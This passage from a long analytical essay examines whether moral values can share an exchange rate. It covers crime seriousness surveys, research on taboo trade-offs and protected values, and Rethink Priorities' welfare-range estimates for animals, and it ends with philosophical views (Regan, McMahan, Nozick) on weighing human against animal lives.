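More probably they were scoring the crime as an act, and in each case somebody made one decision to plant one bomb. Other scores fit this explanation. Trying to shoot someone dead with a gun that misfires scores 16.4, more than perjury, even though the victim is unharmed. A husband stabbing his wife to death scores 39.2, while a wife stabbing her husband to death scores 27.9. The scores therefore mix how bad the outcome is with how wrong the act is, and don't give a separate exchange rate for either.

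Some of the averages make no sense. A bomb that injures 20 people scored 30.5, while one that injures a single person scored 33.0. A factory that pollutes a city's water scored 13.0, but only 6.9 if the pollution also made somebody ill. The bureau's explanation is that nobody scored all 204 crimes, so the people who scored one version may never have seen the other. Rates pooled from many people can therefore be inconsistent even if each person's own rates are not.

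Scores for different offences in a single event add up better. Wellford and Wiatrowski (1975) had 118 students at Florida State University score events that combined several offences, and the scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of the scores for the separate offences. In the national survey, the sums matched fairly well except when a serious crime was combined with a large loss. Kidnapping scored 21.2 and stealing $1,000 scored 6.9, a total of 28.1, but kidnapping for a $1,000 ransom scored 24.5, so the money added about half as much as it scored alone.

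The seriousness of a theft rose in proportion to the sum stolen raised to the power 0.27, so a theft had to be about 13 times as large to be twice as serious. The survey didn't ask its thousands of respondents to put a price on a life, but if we extend the formula far beyond the $10,000 at which its data stop, a theft of about $560,000 is as serious as a killing. The true figure is probably higher, since the formula overestimates the seriousness of the one bank burglary in the survey that netted $100,000.

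### Anger at being asked

Only 3.2% of the people eligible for the crime survey refused to take part. People respond differently to questions that mention the price openly. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied what they call sacred values, which a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance". A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, usually money.

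The researchers ran five experiments, the first two on taboo trade-offs. In the first, political activists from across the spectrum judged routine deals, such as paying for a house or a gardener, and illegal ones, such as buying human organs or babies. The researchers expected free-market libertarians to object least and Marxists most. For the second, they made no special effort to recruit activists. In both experiments, people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage, which includes anger, harsh judgements of character and a wish to punish. They also engaged in what the researchers call moral cleansing, acting to reaffirm the threatened value.

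The theory behind these experiments resembles Raz's view that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of having a companion. The theory predicts that observers will be angrier at someone who thinks longer about a taboo trade-off, even if that person rejects it. This is odd on a simple economic view, where careful thought should count in someone's favour.

The outrage is evidence about what people consider decent, but it is poor evidence that no exchange rate exists. The other three experiments help to show why, since none of them involved a trade-off. Two concerned statistics about race, and people committed to racial equality were angriest at anyone who used such figures to judge individuals. In the last, Christian fundamentalists rejected suggestions like the idea that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary, and just considering such ideas led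 them to moral cleansing. If people react this way to a statistic that may be accurate, their reaction to a price does not show that the price is meaningless. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that people's actual choices may not match what they declare about sacred values.

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. They may have had an exchange rate all along and needed a respectable way to use it, but the new wording could equally have confused them or persuaded them that they faced a different choice.

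Lying to save a life would strike most people as a tragic trade-off at worst, since honesty and life both matter greatly. Newman's ranking sounds shocking partly because he treats life as an ordinary good. He holds that the soul is sacred and starvation is a worldly affliction, so letting someone lie to feed millions would be a taboo trade of something sacred for something worldly. Two people can therefore agree that sacred things should not be traded for ordinary ones and still disagree about which things are sacred.

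### Refusals that give way

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for anything. They suggested that these values come from absolute rules about actions, not from a view of how bad the consequences are. If so, people with such a value should care little about how much harm is done, and more about their own actions than about other people's. Some people with a protected value for forests do say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say that one shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase doesn't affect any forest.

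Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people refuse trade-offs. They asked 50 students in interviews whether each of 13 actions could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, 57% of the answers were that no benefit could be great enough. The figure was 58% for cutting down an old-growth forest and 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river.

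The interviewer then asked the students to think of a benefit that would make each action acceptable. They found one for 53% of their refusals, but withdrew only about 10% of them. So many students named a benefit that might justify the act but still said that nothing could. They may not have noticed the conflict, or have meant "never" as a rule for practical life, where such benefits don't arise.

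In a second experiment, 50 people online chose among several such explanations. In 38% of cases they said they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable, and in 30% they said it would be acceptable in order to save a human life. People could pick more than one answer, but a substantial minority of refusals seem to be meant literally.

In another experiment, Baron and Leshner set two protected values against each other. People resolved the conflict much as they would any other, though they tended to think such conflicts don't happen in reality. People were also less likely to refuse a trade when the harm was small or unlikely, even though they said the amount of harm made no difference.

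The people in these last experiments did not behave like the imaginary judge in Huemer's objection to absolute prohibitions, who can convict nobody. But they may not have given the prohibited act a finite weight. Someone who ignores very small risks, as Lee-Stronach and Smith allow, would also stop refusing when the probability was low enough, and would still refuse any trade that made the harm certain. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to raise the benefit as well as lower the risk. A person with a finite weight will accept a larger risk for a larger benefit, whereas a person who merely ignores small risks will stop at the same level of risk whatever the benefit.

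There is also some doubt about whether protected values are rules against acting. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found in three experiments that people with protected values were especially opposed to causing harm by acting, compared with letting the same harm happen. A deontologist's constraint against killing makes a similar distinction. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that their participants' protected values went more often with a duty to act than with a prohibition. People with strong protected values also gave the same answers however the researchers framed the choice, while the framing easily swayed people with few such values.

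How much people care about quantity also seems to depend on how they are asked. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, reproduced the earlier indifference to quantity with one way of asking but not with another. The indifference may therefore come partly from the questions and not only from people's values.

### Choosing how many to sacrifice

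Unlike the studies above, *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) checked whether one person's trade-offs fit together across many choices. It used a wartime version of the trolley problem. The usual trolley problem allows two answers, to sacrifice someone or not. This version also allowed answers in between, and the researchers varied how many people would have to die for each life saved.

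Many participants chose a compromise, sacrificing some people but fewer than they could have. Their judgements also satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a strict test of consistency used in economics. Roughly, it requires that a person's choices never contradict each other about which options are better.

A hypothetical case shows how someone could trade off deaths inconsistently. Suppose 100 soldiers will die unless a commander bombs a town, and each civilian killed saves one soldier. A participant who says that 30 civilians should die judges 30 civilian and 70 soldier deaths to be better than 100 soldier deaths. Now suppose each civilian killed saves two soldiers, so killing 30 would leave only 40 soldiers to die. If the participant now says that the commander should kill nobody, the two answers conflict, because they imply that killing 30 civilians is better than killing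 none when it saves 30 soldiers but worse when it saves 60.

People who avoid such conflicts across many versions judge more consistently than the crime survey's averages would suggest. But following a simple rule is enough to pass the test. Someone who never sacrifices a civilian, whatever the number of soldiers, always passes, as does someone who always minimizes total deaths. The evidence that people make trade-offs therefore comes from compromises between these rules, and passing the test shows that those compromises are not haphazard.

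The compromises are also evidence against a fixed exchange rate. Suppose one civilian death were always as bad as 1.5 soldier deaths. If each civilian killed saved two soldiers, the commander should keep killing civilians as long as each death saved two more. If each saved only one, the commander should kill nobody. Stopping partway would be as good as going on only if each death saved exactly 1.5 soldiers, and even then it would be no better. A person who thinks it best to stop at 30 must believe that each further civilian death is worse than the one before, or that each further soldier saved matters less, so their exchange rate changes with the number of deaths. Simple addition cannot represent this, but a cardinal scale can.

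The researchers' explanation, published by UC Santa Barbara, is that people's duties to children, parents, friends and allies often conflict, and that partly meeting each duty would often have served our ancestors better than neglecting one entirely. Guzmán and colleagues argue that neither deliberate reasoning nor a struggle between emotion and reason can account for the results. This contradicts a well-known "dual-process" theory of moral judgement, which the psychologist Joshua Greene has defended. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) maintain that no version of his theory can explain why people who compromise are so consistent.

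Whichever side is right about the psychology, consistency doesn't show that people use the correct rate. A participant who valued a foreign civilian's life at a hundredth of a soldier's could pass the consistency test as easily as one who valued them equally. If natural selection favoured the ability to make these trade-offs because it helped our ancestors raise more children, we have no particular reason to expect the resulting weights to be right.

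## Can human and animal welfare be measured on one scale?

Weighing a chicken's pain at a thousandth of a human's can be consistent, and so can weighing it at a third. In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer proposed choosing between such rates by the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which an interest counts the same whoever has it. On this principle, if a burn hurts a pig as much as another burn hurts a child, the two pains are equally bad.

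The principle replaces most of the moral question with the factual question of how large an animal's pains are compared with ours. A cardinal answer would give an exchange rate between pains. People who think humans have a higher moral status would then multiply that rate by a second number. The principle doesn't imply that pigs and children feel the same pains, or that their lives matter equally.

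### From behaviour to a number

Rethink Priorities tried to answer the factual question in its Moral Weight Project from 2021 to 2023. Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, led the project and edited the resulting book, *Weighing animal welfare* (2024). The project estimates each species' welfare range, which is the distance between the best and worst welfare an animal can have at a given time. It sets the human range at 1, so an animal with a range of 0.1 has highs and lows a tenth as far apart as ours.

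The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. On this view, an animal's welfare range depends on how intense its feelings can get. Nobody can measure that directly, so the researchers asked what pleasure and pain might be for. Feelings may help animals learn, or let them compare options on a common scale. If so, animals that learn and decide in more complex ways may have a wider range of feeling.

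The team then searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. One trait is reversal learning, the ability to drop a habit that no longer earns a reward and take up another. They scored each trait from "likely yes" to "likely no", used "unknown" where they found no research, and lowered the estimate where evidence was missing.

Scoring took some judgement. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* describes how reviewers first gave honey bees a "lean yes" and pigs a "lean no" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C). They had held the two species to different standards, so they changed the pigs' score. They also scored traits only as present or absent, which means a hen's care for her chicks counts as much as a human parent's.

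The team used several models to turn the scores into numbers and combined the results by simulation. They made a small adjustment for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than we do. Finally, they allowed for the chance that an animal feels nothing. An animal with a 50% chance of being sentient, and a range of 0.4 if it is, has an expected range of 0.2. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document for the project, gives average probabilities of sentience of 0.925 for pigs, 0.876 for chickens and 0.466 for bees.

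These are some of the 2023 results. The last column divides 1 by the median.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Animals per human at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 1.9 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 3.0 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 4.7 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 11 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 14 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 32 |
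| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 500 |

A chicken's welfare range could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.869 of a human's, which is equivalent to anything from 500 chickens per human to little more than one. Much of this spread comes from disagreement between models. The very low figure for pigs comes from a model based on neuron counts, and without that model the 5th percentile for pigs would be 0.20. The figure above 1 comes from a model on which simpler minds may feel pain more intensely, because they have fewer other experiences to dilute it.

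Rethink Priorities denies that one person equals three chickens. Its welfare ranges compare how intense feelings can be at one moment, but lives also differ in length. If a laying hen lives for a year and a half and a person for 80 years, the hen's lifetime capacity for welfare is 0.332 × 1.5 ÷ 80, or about 0.6% of the person's, so about 160 hens would equal one human. The three-to-one rate applies to equal stretches of time, which is the relevant comparison when choosing whose suffering to relieve this year.

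### How badly off is a hen?

To compare welfare across species, we need to know both an animal's welfare range and where in that range the animal is. In Rethink Priorities' illustration, a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, and hens are half as badly off as a hen can be in conventional cages and a quarter as badly off in cage-free barns. Moving from a cage to a barn therefore improves a hen's welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range, which is worth 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025, on the human scale. On these figures, forty hens together gain as much from a year in a barn instead of a cage as one person gains from an extra year of healthy life.

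This calculation assumes that the worst an animal can feel is as far below neutral as the best is above it. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −9 to 1. The chicken's range is still a tenth of the human's, but the reform is now worth 0.25 × 9 ÷ 50, or 0.045, nearly twice as much as before.

"Half as badly off" is a cardinal judgement, and people who assess animal welfare usually make ordinal ones. Fischer's *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025) gives the example of a standard system that grades problems from A (none) to E (very severe). The grades don't show whether moving an animal from E to D helps it as much as moving it from C to B. Some economists have built cardinal scores anyway. Romain Espinosa's index gives an animal 0 to 4 points for how badly its keepers violate each of five freedoms, such as freedom from hunger, then subtracts a fifteenth of the total from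 1. An animal with severe violations of all five, at 3 points each, scores 0. One with very severe violations of all five scores −1/3, which represents a state worse than death.

Fischer admits that many animal scientists deliberately avoid such indexes, because the equal steps are an assumption and nobody has shown that a point of hunger is as bad as a point of fear. He argues for using them anyway because governments already compare the costs and benefits of regulations in money, and usually leave out animals whose welfare has no number. Asking the public what it would pay doesn't solve this. In one well-known study, people offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. In *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) propose putting different species' potential for wellbeing on a single scale for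 use in cost-benefit comparisons. The need to count animals in these comparisons is a good reason to have some number, but it doesn't show that a particular scale is correct.

### Later figures

The 2024 book keeps the basic method but changes the numbers. Its averages for pigs (0.44) and chickens (0.40) are close to the earlier medians, but the carp figure rises from 0.089 to 0.24 and the shrimp figure at least doubles. In July 2025 Fischer said that Rethink Priorities now stands behind only the book's estimates.

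Those estimates blend three models of what an animal's range would be if it were sentient. The weights are 10% for a model that assigns every species the human range, 30% for a model based on the brain, and 60% for a model that adds up traits. An animal that scored zero on the brain model could still reach 0.7. That is a strange result if feelings depend on brains, and the weighting helps explain why the estimates for small animals are so high.

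In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer states the main finding more modestly than the decimals suggest, saying that many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than human ones. In 2023 the team gave only a 65% chance that humans and the vertebrates they studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other, even assuming hedonism and sentience. They also admitted that they have no independent way to check the estimates, because no animal's welfare range is already known.

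### Counting neurons

Neuron counts are the obvious alternative to a list of traits. Scott Alexander's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) gives chickens 50 million cortical neurons and humans 16 billion. By that ratio, one human would count as much as 320 chickens, about a hundred times as many as Rethink Priorities' median implies.

The two methods differ even more for small animals. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' 2026 post *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* notes that shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as humans. The commenter calculates that the book's ranges are roughly proportional to neuron count raised to the power 0.188. At that rate, an animal would need about 200,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the range.

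More neurons need not mean more intense pain. Adam Shriver, who reviewed the question for Rethink Priorities, found no good evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the abilities relevant to welfare. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) raises the moral objection that people also differ in their number of neurons, so a rule that discounts mice for having fewer would discount some humans too. This objection is serious if neurons are taken to matter in themselves. It is weaker if they are taken as evidence of how much an animal feels, since many of the traits on Rethink Priorities' list also vary among people.

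To see whether neuron counts match people's moral opinions, Alexander asked Tumblr users who believed that animals have moral value how many of each animal would be worth one human. Fifty people answered, 21 of them vegetarians. Their median answers were very close to the neuron ratios, except for lobsters.

Alexander later marked the post as partially retracted and said he was no longer confident in it. One of his readers ran a larger survey that shows why the post is hard to rely on. The reader paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, three cents each and collected 263 responses.

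| Animal | Number per human by cortical neurons | Alexander's survey | Reader's survey | Reader's survey, half with the most varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 25 | 200 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 1,000 |

In the second survey, the median answer was that three cows are worth one human, compared with fifty in Alexander's. Some of the workers probably answered carelessly, since 12% gave every animal the same value. The reader tried to remove such answers by keeping only the half of respondents whose figures varied most, and the medians moved back towards Alexander's. But the respondents whose figures varied most were mostly those who typed large numbers, so keeping them would have raised the medians even if nobody had answered carelessly.

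Even a perfect match would have shown only that people's opinions follow neuron counts, because the respondents knew no more about what a lobster feels than anyone else.

### Twenty-seven billion chickens

In his 2015 post *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions*, Alexander argued that the exact exchange rate hardly matters. If a thousand chickens have the moral weight of one human, he wrote, chicken suffering alone is probably within a factor of ten of all human suffering. Only a remarkably precise choice of weights would make animal and human suffering similar in total. Otherwise animals should either not count at all or "totally swamp every other concern".

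We can test this. Recent estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the number of chickens alive at any one time at roughly 25 to 35 billion. The table uses 27 billion chickens and 8.3 billion people.

| Chickens per human | Where the rate comes from | Human equivalents | As a share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Alexander's 2015 example | 27 million | 0.3% |
| 320 | Neuron counts | 84 million | 1% |
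| 25 | The Mechanical Turk survey | 1.1 billion | 13% |
| 3 | Rethink Priorities' 2023 median | 9 billion | 108% |

If 1,000 chickens have the same capacity for suffering as one human, the world's chickens together have as much as the population of a medium-sized country. They have more than all of humanity if the ratio is three to one.

An animal's capacity for suffering is different from how much it suffers, and farmed chickens probably live much closer to the bottom of their range than most people do. For Alexander's statement about the 1,000 to one rate to be true, the average chicken would have to use about 30 times as large a share of its capacity for suffering as the average person. If chickens are half as badly off as possible, people would have to be less than 2% as badly off as possible, which could be true but isn't obvious.

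Suppose, as a guess, that the average chicken is 50% as badly off as possible and the average person 5%. Total chicken suffering and total human suffering are then equal at an exchange rate of about 33 chickens per human, and neither total is more than ten times the other if the rate is between about 3 and 325. The neuron count and the Mechanical Turk median both fall inside this range, and Rethink Priorities' median is at its edge. The highest rate in the range is a hundred times the lowest, so choosing a rate within it takes no remarkable precision. For chickens, then, Alexander's claim about totals is wrong.

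Insects fit his claim much better. A common estimate is that ten quintillion (10<sup>19</sup>) are alive at any time. If an insect has even a billionth of a human's welfare range, insects amount to 10 billion human equivalents. Few people would have any confidence in a weight low enough to make insects unimportant, unless they thought insects felt nothing.

Donors care more about what each dollar does than about totals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. Suppose each hen gains one cage-free year, worth a quarter of the negative half of her range, as before. With a welfare range of w, a dollar spent on these campaigns buys 200 × 0.25 × w, or 50w, healthy human years. Suppose also that saving a child's life adds 50 healthy years and costs $3,340, the figure Alexander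 used for his murderous millionaire. A dollar spent on saving children buys 50 ÷ 3,340 healthy years. The two uses of a dollar do equal good when w is 1/3,340.

Spending on hens therefore does more good at any rate below 3,340 chickens per human, which includes every rate in the table. At Rethink Priorities' median rate, it does about 1,100 times as much good. Both cost figures are about a decade old. If sparing a hen now costs ten times as much, the break-even rate falls to 334 chickens per human. Spending on hens would then do barely more good at the neuron-count rate, and helping the child would do more good at the median rate in Alexander's survey.

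The rest of the all-or-nothing effect comes from maximising, which lets a small difference in the exchange rate redirect a whole donation. A donor who sends every dollar where it does the most good will give everything to hens at 3,000 chickens per human and everything to children at 4,000, at least until the better charity runs out of good uses for money.

Alexander accepted the argument but did not fully act on it. He compared it to the earlier step from caring about one's own community to caring about foreigners, which also makes most local charities look unimportant. He decided to give something to each wider circle and keep the rest "for the sake of my sanity", and admitted he had no principled defence of this.

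### Which side to hold fixed

Each calculation so far has used one rate, but nobody knows the right one. If we average the possible rates, weighted by how likely each is, the result depends on whether we express chickens in humans or humans in chickens. Suppose two theories of animal pain are equally likely, one implying 10 chickens per human and the other 1,000. Averaging these rates gives 505 chickens per human. Averaging the same rates as humans per chicken gives 0.0505, or about 20 chickens per human.

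| | Value of a chicken, if a human counts 1 | Value of a human, if a chicken counts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A (50%) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Theory B (50%) | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Average | 0.0505 | 505 |
| Resulting rate | About 20 chickens per human | 505 chickens per human |

Holding the human's value fixed favors helping 100 chickens over giving one human the same relative benefit, while holding the chicken's value fixed favors helping the human. If theory B gave chickens no weight at all, one human would still be worth 20 chickens with the human's value fixed, but infinitely many with the chicken's value fixed.

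Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, compared this to the two-envelopes problem in decision theory. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other. Suppose the envelope you pick holds X. The other holds either 2X or X/2, which averages 1.25X, so you should apparently swap. By the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat X as the same amount in both cases, when it is the smaller amount if the other envelope holds 2X and the larger amount if the other holds X/2. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping either gains or loses $10.

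Defenders of the Moral Weight Project answer that we should hold the human fixed because we know our own pain directly. A toothache hurts the same whatever we learn about chickens, and it would not hurt less if we discovered that the human brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion. If we instead fix the chicken's value at 1, a human pain becomes a hundred times as bad under theory B as under theory A, although nothing about the human has changed. If the defenders are right, the correct average is 20 chickens per human.

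If an intelligent chicken used the same argument but held its own pain fixed, it would get 505. The chicken and the human would disagree despite having the same theories and the same probabilities. Defenders can say that each knows something the other doesn't, namely how its own pain feels. This seems right, though it means that the best rate for a person to act on depends partly on the fact that they are a person.

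The answer also works only if the uncertainty is factual. Someone may instead be unsure about a moral question, such as whether a chicken's pain counts for as much as an equal human pain, and introspection doesn't settle that. Tomasik thinks moral theories that disagree on this have no common unit, so their verdicts can't be meaningfully averaged. The problem can arise even among human goods. If a pleasure is equally likely to be worth twice or half as much as achieving an ambition, then the pleasure is worth 1.25 times as much as the ambition on average when we hold the ambition's value fixed, but the reverse is true when we hold the pleasure's value fixed.

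The geometric mean avoids the asymmetry. It is 100 for 10 and 1,000, and 0.01 for 0.1 and 0.001, so both columns give 100 chickens per human. But the geometric mean is not an expected value, and any chance that chickens have zero weight makes their average weight zero.

Another approach is to keep the theories separate and let each one direct a share of the money in proportion to its probability. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations for human and animal causes, works in roughly this way and includes 14 worldviews. The result still depends on how one divides up the views. A donor who splits "animals matter a great deal" into three versions may give that view three shares instead of one, unless the versions divide a single share. The choice of options also matters. The same commenter on the fund's announcement complained that a quiz for its donors offered nothing between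 giving animals no weight and giving a shrimp 0.1% of a human's, although neuron counts suggest a figure a thousand times lower.

### Tortured Tim

Many people reject the project's estimates because they reject hedonism. They think that friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better beyond how they make it feel, and that chickens have few or none of these goods. If so, human welfare has a wider range than human feelings do.

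Fischer and colleagues used a thought experiment to limit how much wider the human welfare range could be than that of other animals. In it, Tortured Tim is in extreme physical pain but has love, friends, knowledge and skills. It seems implausible that his life is going well overall. So these other goods, however valuable, do not outweigh the worst pain.

Suppose human feelings run from −H to H, and the other goods and their opposites run from −G to G. If Tim has the worst feelings and all the other goods, and is still no better than neutral, then −H + G is at most 0, so G is at most H. The whole human range is 2H + 2G, which is at most 4H, or twice the range of feeling alone. Counting the other goods would therefore at most halve a chicken's range relative to a human's, even if chickens had none of those goods. Rethink Priorities allows for a larger cut, of about two-thirds, which would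 reduce the chicken median from 0.332 to about 0.11, or nine chickens per human.

One reply compares Tim with his torturer, Tommy, who feels fine. Many people would rather be Tim than Tommy, so being decent may outweigh even extreme pain. But people can prefer Tim's life because Tommy's is evil and still think Tommy's life is going better for Tommy. The welfare range concerns only how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

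A better reply is that the algebra adds the two kinds of good as though they were independent. Someone in agony can hardly enjoy a friendship or use what they know, so those goods may be worth little to Tim while he is being tortured and a great deal to him on an ordinary day. If so, his situation puts no limit on G. Tim's case does show that no life is good during extreme torture, but one can accept this and still think that most of what makes an ordinary human life good is missing from a chicken's.

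The thought experiment works better for pain. If Tim's agony can outweigh everything else in his life, preventing agony is extremely important whoever feels it, and a chicken's lack of knowledge or ambition gives no reason to discount a pain as intense as his.

### Is there anything to compare?

Some critics object to the scale itself. According to *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denies that experiences can be added up across individuals: "my orgasms cannot be traded off against others' agony". Christopher Belshaw argues that an animal's later pleasures can't make up for its earlier suffering, because its mind doesn't connect the two. Tatjana Višak replies that if pleasure can compensate for pain in people, it should do so in animals too, since the value of pleasure doesn't come only from how a life fits together.

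Harnad's objection does not remove the need for a common scale. Even if one creature's pleasure can never justify another's agony, we may still have to choose between preventing the agony of one human and preventing the agony of many chickens.

Heather Browning objects in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023) that the data support more than one conclusion. If two hens share a cage and one has twice as much stress hormone in her blood, she may be suffering more, or her body may release more of the hormone for the same amount of suffering. We can't tell which by measuring, because we can only measure indicators of a feeling, not the feeling itself. Assuming that similar animals have similar feelings helps us compare two hens, but it helps much less with a hen and a human, and hardly at all with a shrimp and a human.

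There may still be a true answer, in which case the spread in Rethink Priorities' figures represents ignorance, and better research could narrow it. Some people suspect that no fact settles how many chickens' pains equal one human's. They could treat the range of rates that fit the evidence as an imprecise exchange rate. Suppose the rates run from 3 to 320 chickens per human. Sparing 1,000 chickens a given share of their pain would then be better than sparing one human the same share of theirs, sparing two chickens would be worse, and sparing 50 would be neither better nor worse.

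Because the evidence leaves so much open, estimates of animals' moral weight depend heavily on the assumptions and on who chooses them. In *Weighing Animal Worth* (2023), the blogger Jeff Kaufman suspects that people rarely study the subject in depth unless they already care unusually strongly about animals. He thinks researchers chosen without regard to such feelings would produce much lower figures. He applied lower weights to an estimate that total welfare on Earth is falling because the growing suffering of livestock outweighs the gains in human welfare. If the animals' weights were a third as large, total welfare would be about flat, and if they were a tenth as large, it would be rising. The choice between hedonism and its rivals could alone change the weights by that much.

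Kaufman's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low. Most people who think they are too high eat chickens, so they also have a stake in the answer.

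## Could one human life outweigh any number of animals?

Any exchange rate between chickens and humans, whether it is 3 or 320, implies that enough chickens matter more than one person. Many people find this absurd, but they may hold different views. Some give humans lexical priority, so that saving one person is better than saving any number of animals. Others think the two cannot be compared. Still others accept a finite rate so high that animals rarely come first.

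These views differ on what a rescuer may do if she can save either one person or a herd of cows. Suppose the finite exchange rate is a million cows per human, and a rescuer may choose freely between incomparable options.

| View | One person or 1,000 cows | One person or a billion cows |
|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | Save the person | Save the person |
| No comparison exists | Either | Either |
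| The rate is finite but very high | Save the person | Save the cows |

People who say "you can't compare a human with a cow" usually mean that one human life outweighs any number of cows. Taken literally, their words mean that the two can't be ranked, which would allow a rescuer to leave a person to die to save cows.

### A million dogs overboard

The philosopher Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, held that one human life could outweigh the lives of any number of animals. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argues that dogs and other mammals have the same inherent value as people, and that nobody may treat them as mere resources on farms or in laboratories. He then imagines four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Regan would throw the dog overboard, because the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would. He would do the same if there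 were a million dogs.

The number makes no difference because Regan does not add up unequal losses. He compares the greatest loss any individual would suffer on each side, and no dog would lose as much as a person would. He does count numbers when the losses are similar, so he would save fifty people rather than one. His view therefore resembles limited aggregation, on which headaches don't count when a life is at stake.

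Peter Singer asked how Regan could accept drowning a million dogs to save one person in a lifeboat but forbid experiments on one dog to find a cure. Regan answered that everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger, whereas the experimenter puts a healthy animal in danger. That is a reasonable distinction between choosing whom to save and choosing whom to harm.

A more serious problem is that Regan's verdict depends on how much each individual would lose, not on species. Suppose one of the four people is 90 and has a week to live. By drowning, this person would lose a week of life and a young dog would lose ten years. By Regan's reasoning, the dog should apparently stay in the boat.

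### Is killing less wrong when the victim loses less?

In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan (1995) examines the idea that killing is worse the more it takes from the victim. This would explain why killing a dog is less bad than killing a person. A dog's future contains fewer and poorer goods than a person's, and the dog has little connection with its later self and few desires about its future. It also has no long-term projects that an early death would make pointless. The same reasoning explains why killing a dog seems worse than killing a frog.

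The idea gives strange results for people, though. McMahan imagines soldiers attacking a village. One soldier shoots Young, who is 20, and another shoots Old, who is 90 and would have died within weeks. Young loses far more, but most people think the two killings are equally wrong. They think the same if one victim is brilliant and cheerful and the other is dull and gloomy.

To test whether people judge the two killings equally wrong only because the killers are equally wicked, McMahan supposes that Young's killer enjoys the killing, while Old's killer acts reluctantly to avoid his comrades' ridicule. The killings still seem equally wrong to him. A bystander who could stop only one killing should save Young, but McMahan thinks this is because Young's death has worse consequences, not because killing Young is a greater wrong.

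McMahan therefore proposes a threshold of mental capacity. The wrongness of killing a being below it depends on how much the victim loses, whereas killing anyone above it is wrong because it fails to respect the victim, and everyone above it deserves equal respect. He suggests that killings above and below the threshold may be incommensurable, so that no number of animal killings could be as wrong as killing one person. That would be lexical priority, as this report uses the term.

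He also finds it plausible that, in a rescue, nobody should save any number of stray dogs rather than Old, even though Old has very little time left. But he thinks Old has no such priority when it comes to pain, and that preventing a certain amount of pain in a few dogs matters more than preventing the same amount in Old.

One argument against the view that a human life outweighs any number of animals' lives starts with a man, Old, who has a week to live and would rather die now than spend that week in agony. His agony would then be worse for him than his death. The same week of agony for ten dogs is worse than Old's agony, so it is also worse than his death. Enough deaths of young dogs seem worse still, since owners put dogs through painful treatment to give them more years of life. If so, enough dogs' deaths are worse than Old's death.

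McMahan could reply that a person's death involves respect in a way that pain does not, so the steps do not measure the same thing. But Old himself prefers death to the agony, and it would be odd if respect for him required others to treat his death as worse.

McMahan himself raises another difficulty with the threshold. Children become rational gradually, but on this view they must go from deserving no respect to deserving full respect. A blurred threshold would spread the change over months without making it smaller. If respect instead grew with a person's capacities, killing a cleverer adult would be worse than killing a less clever one. McMahan leaves this dilemma unresolved.

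### Sums for animals and rules for people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It permits killing an animal whenever this does more good overall, but not killing a person for the same reason. Judith Jarvis Thomson likewise thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five.

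Some common attitudes fit the slogan. Most people accept well-run zoos but would be appalled if someone imprisoned people, even if they were kept just as happy. But the slogan concerns constraints, not the value of outcomes. It rules out killing a person to save any number of cows, but it doesn't settle whether a rescuer should save the person or the cows when neither choice involves killing.

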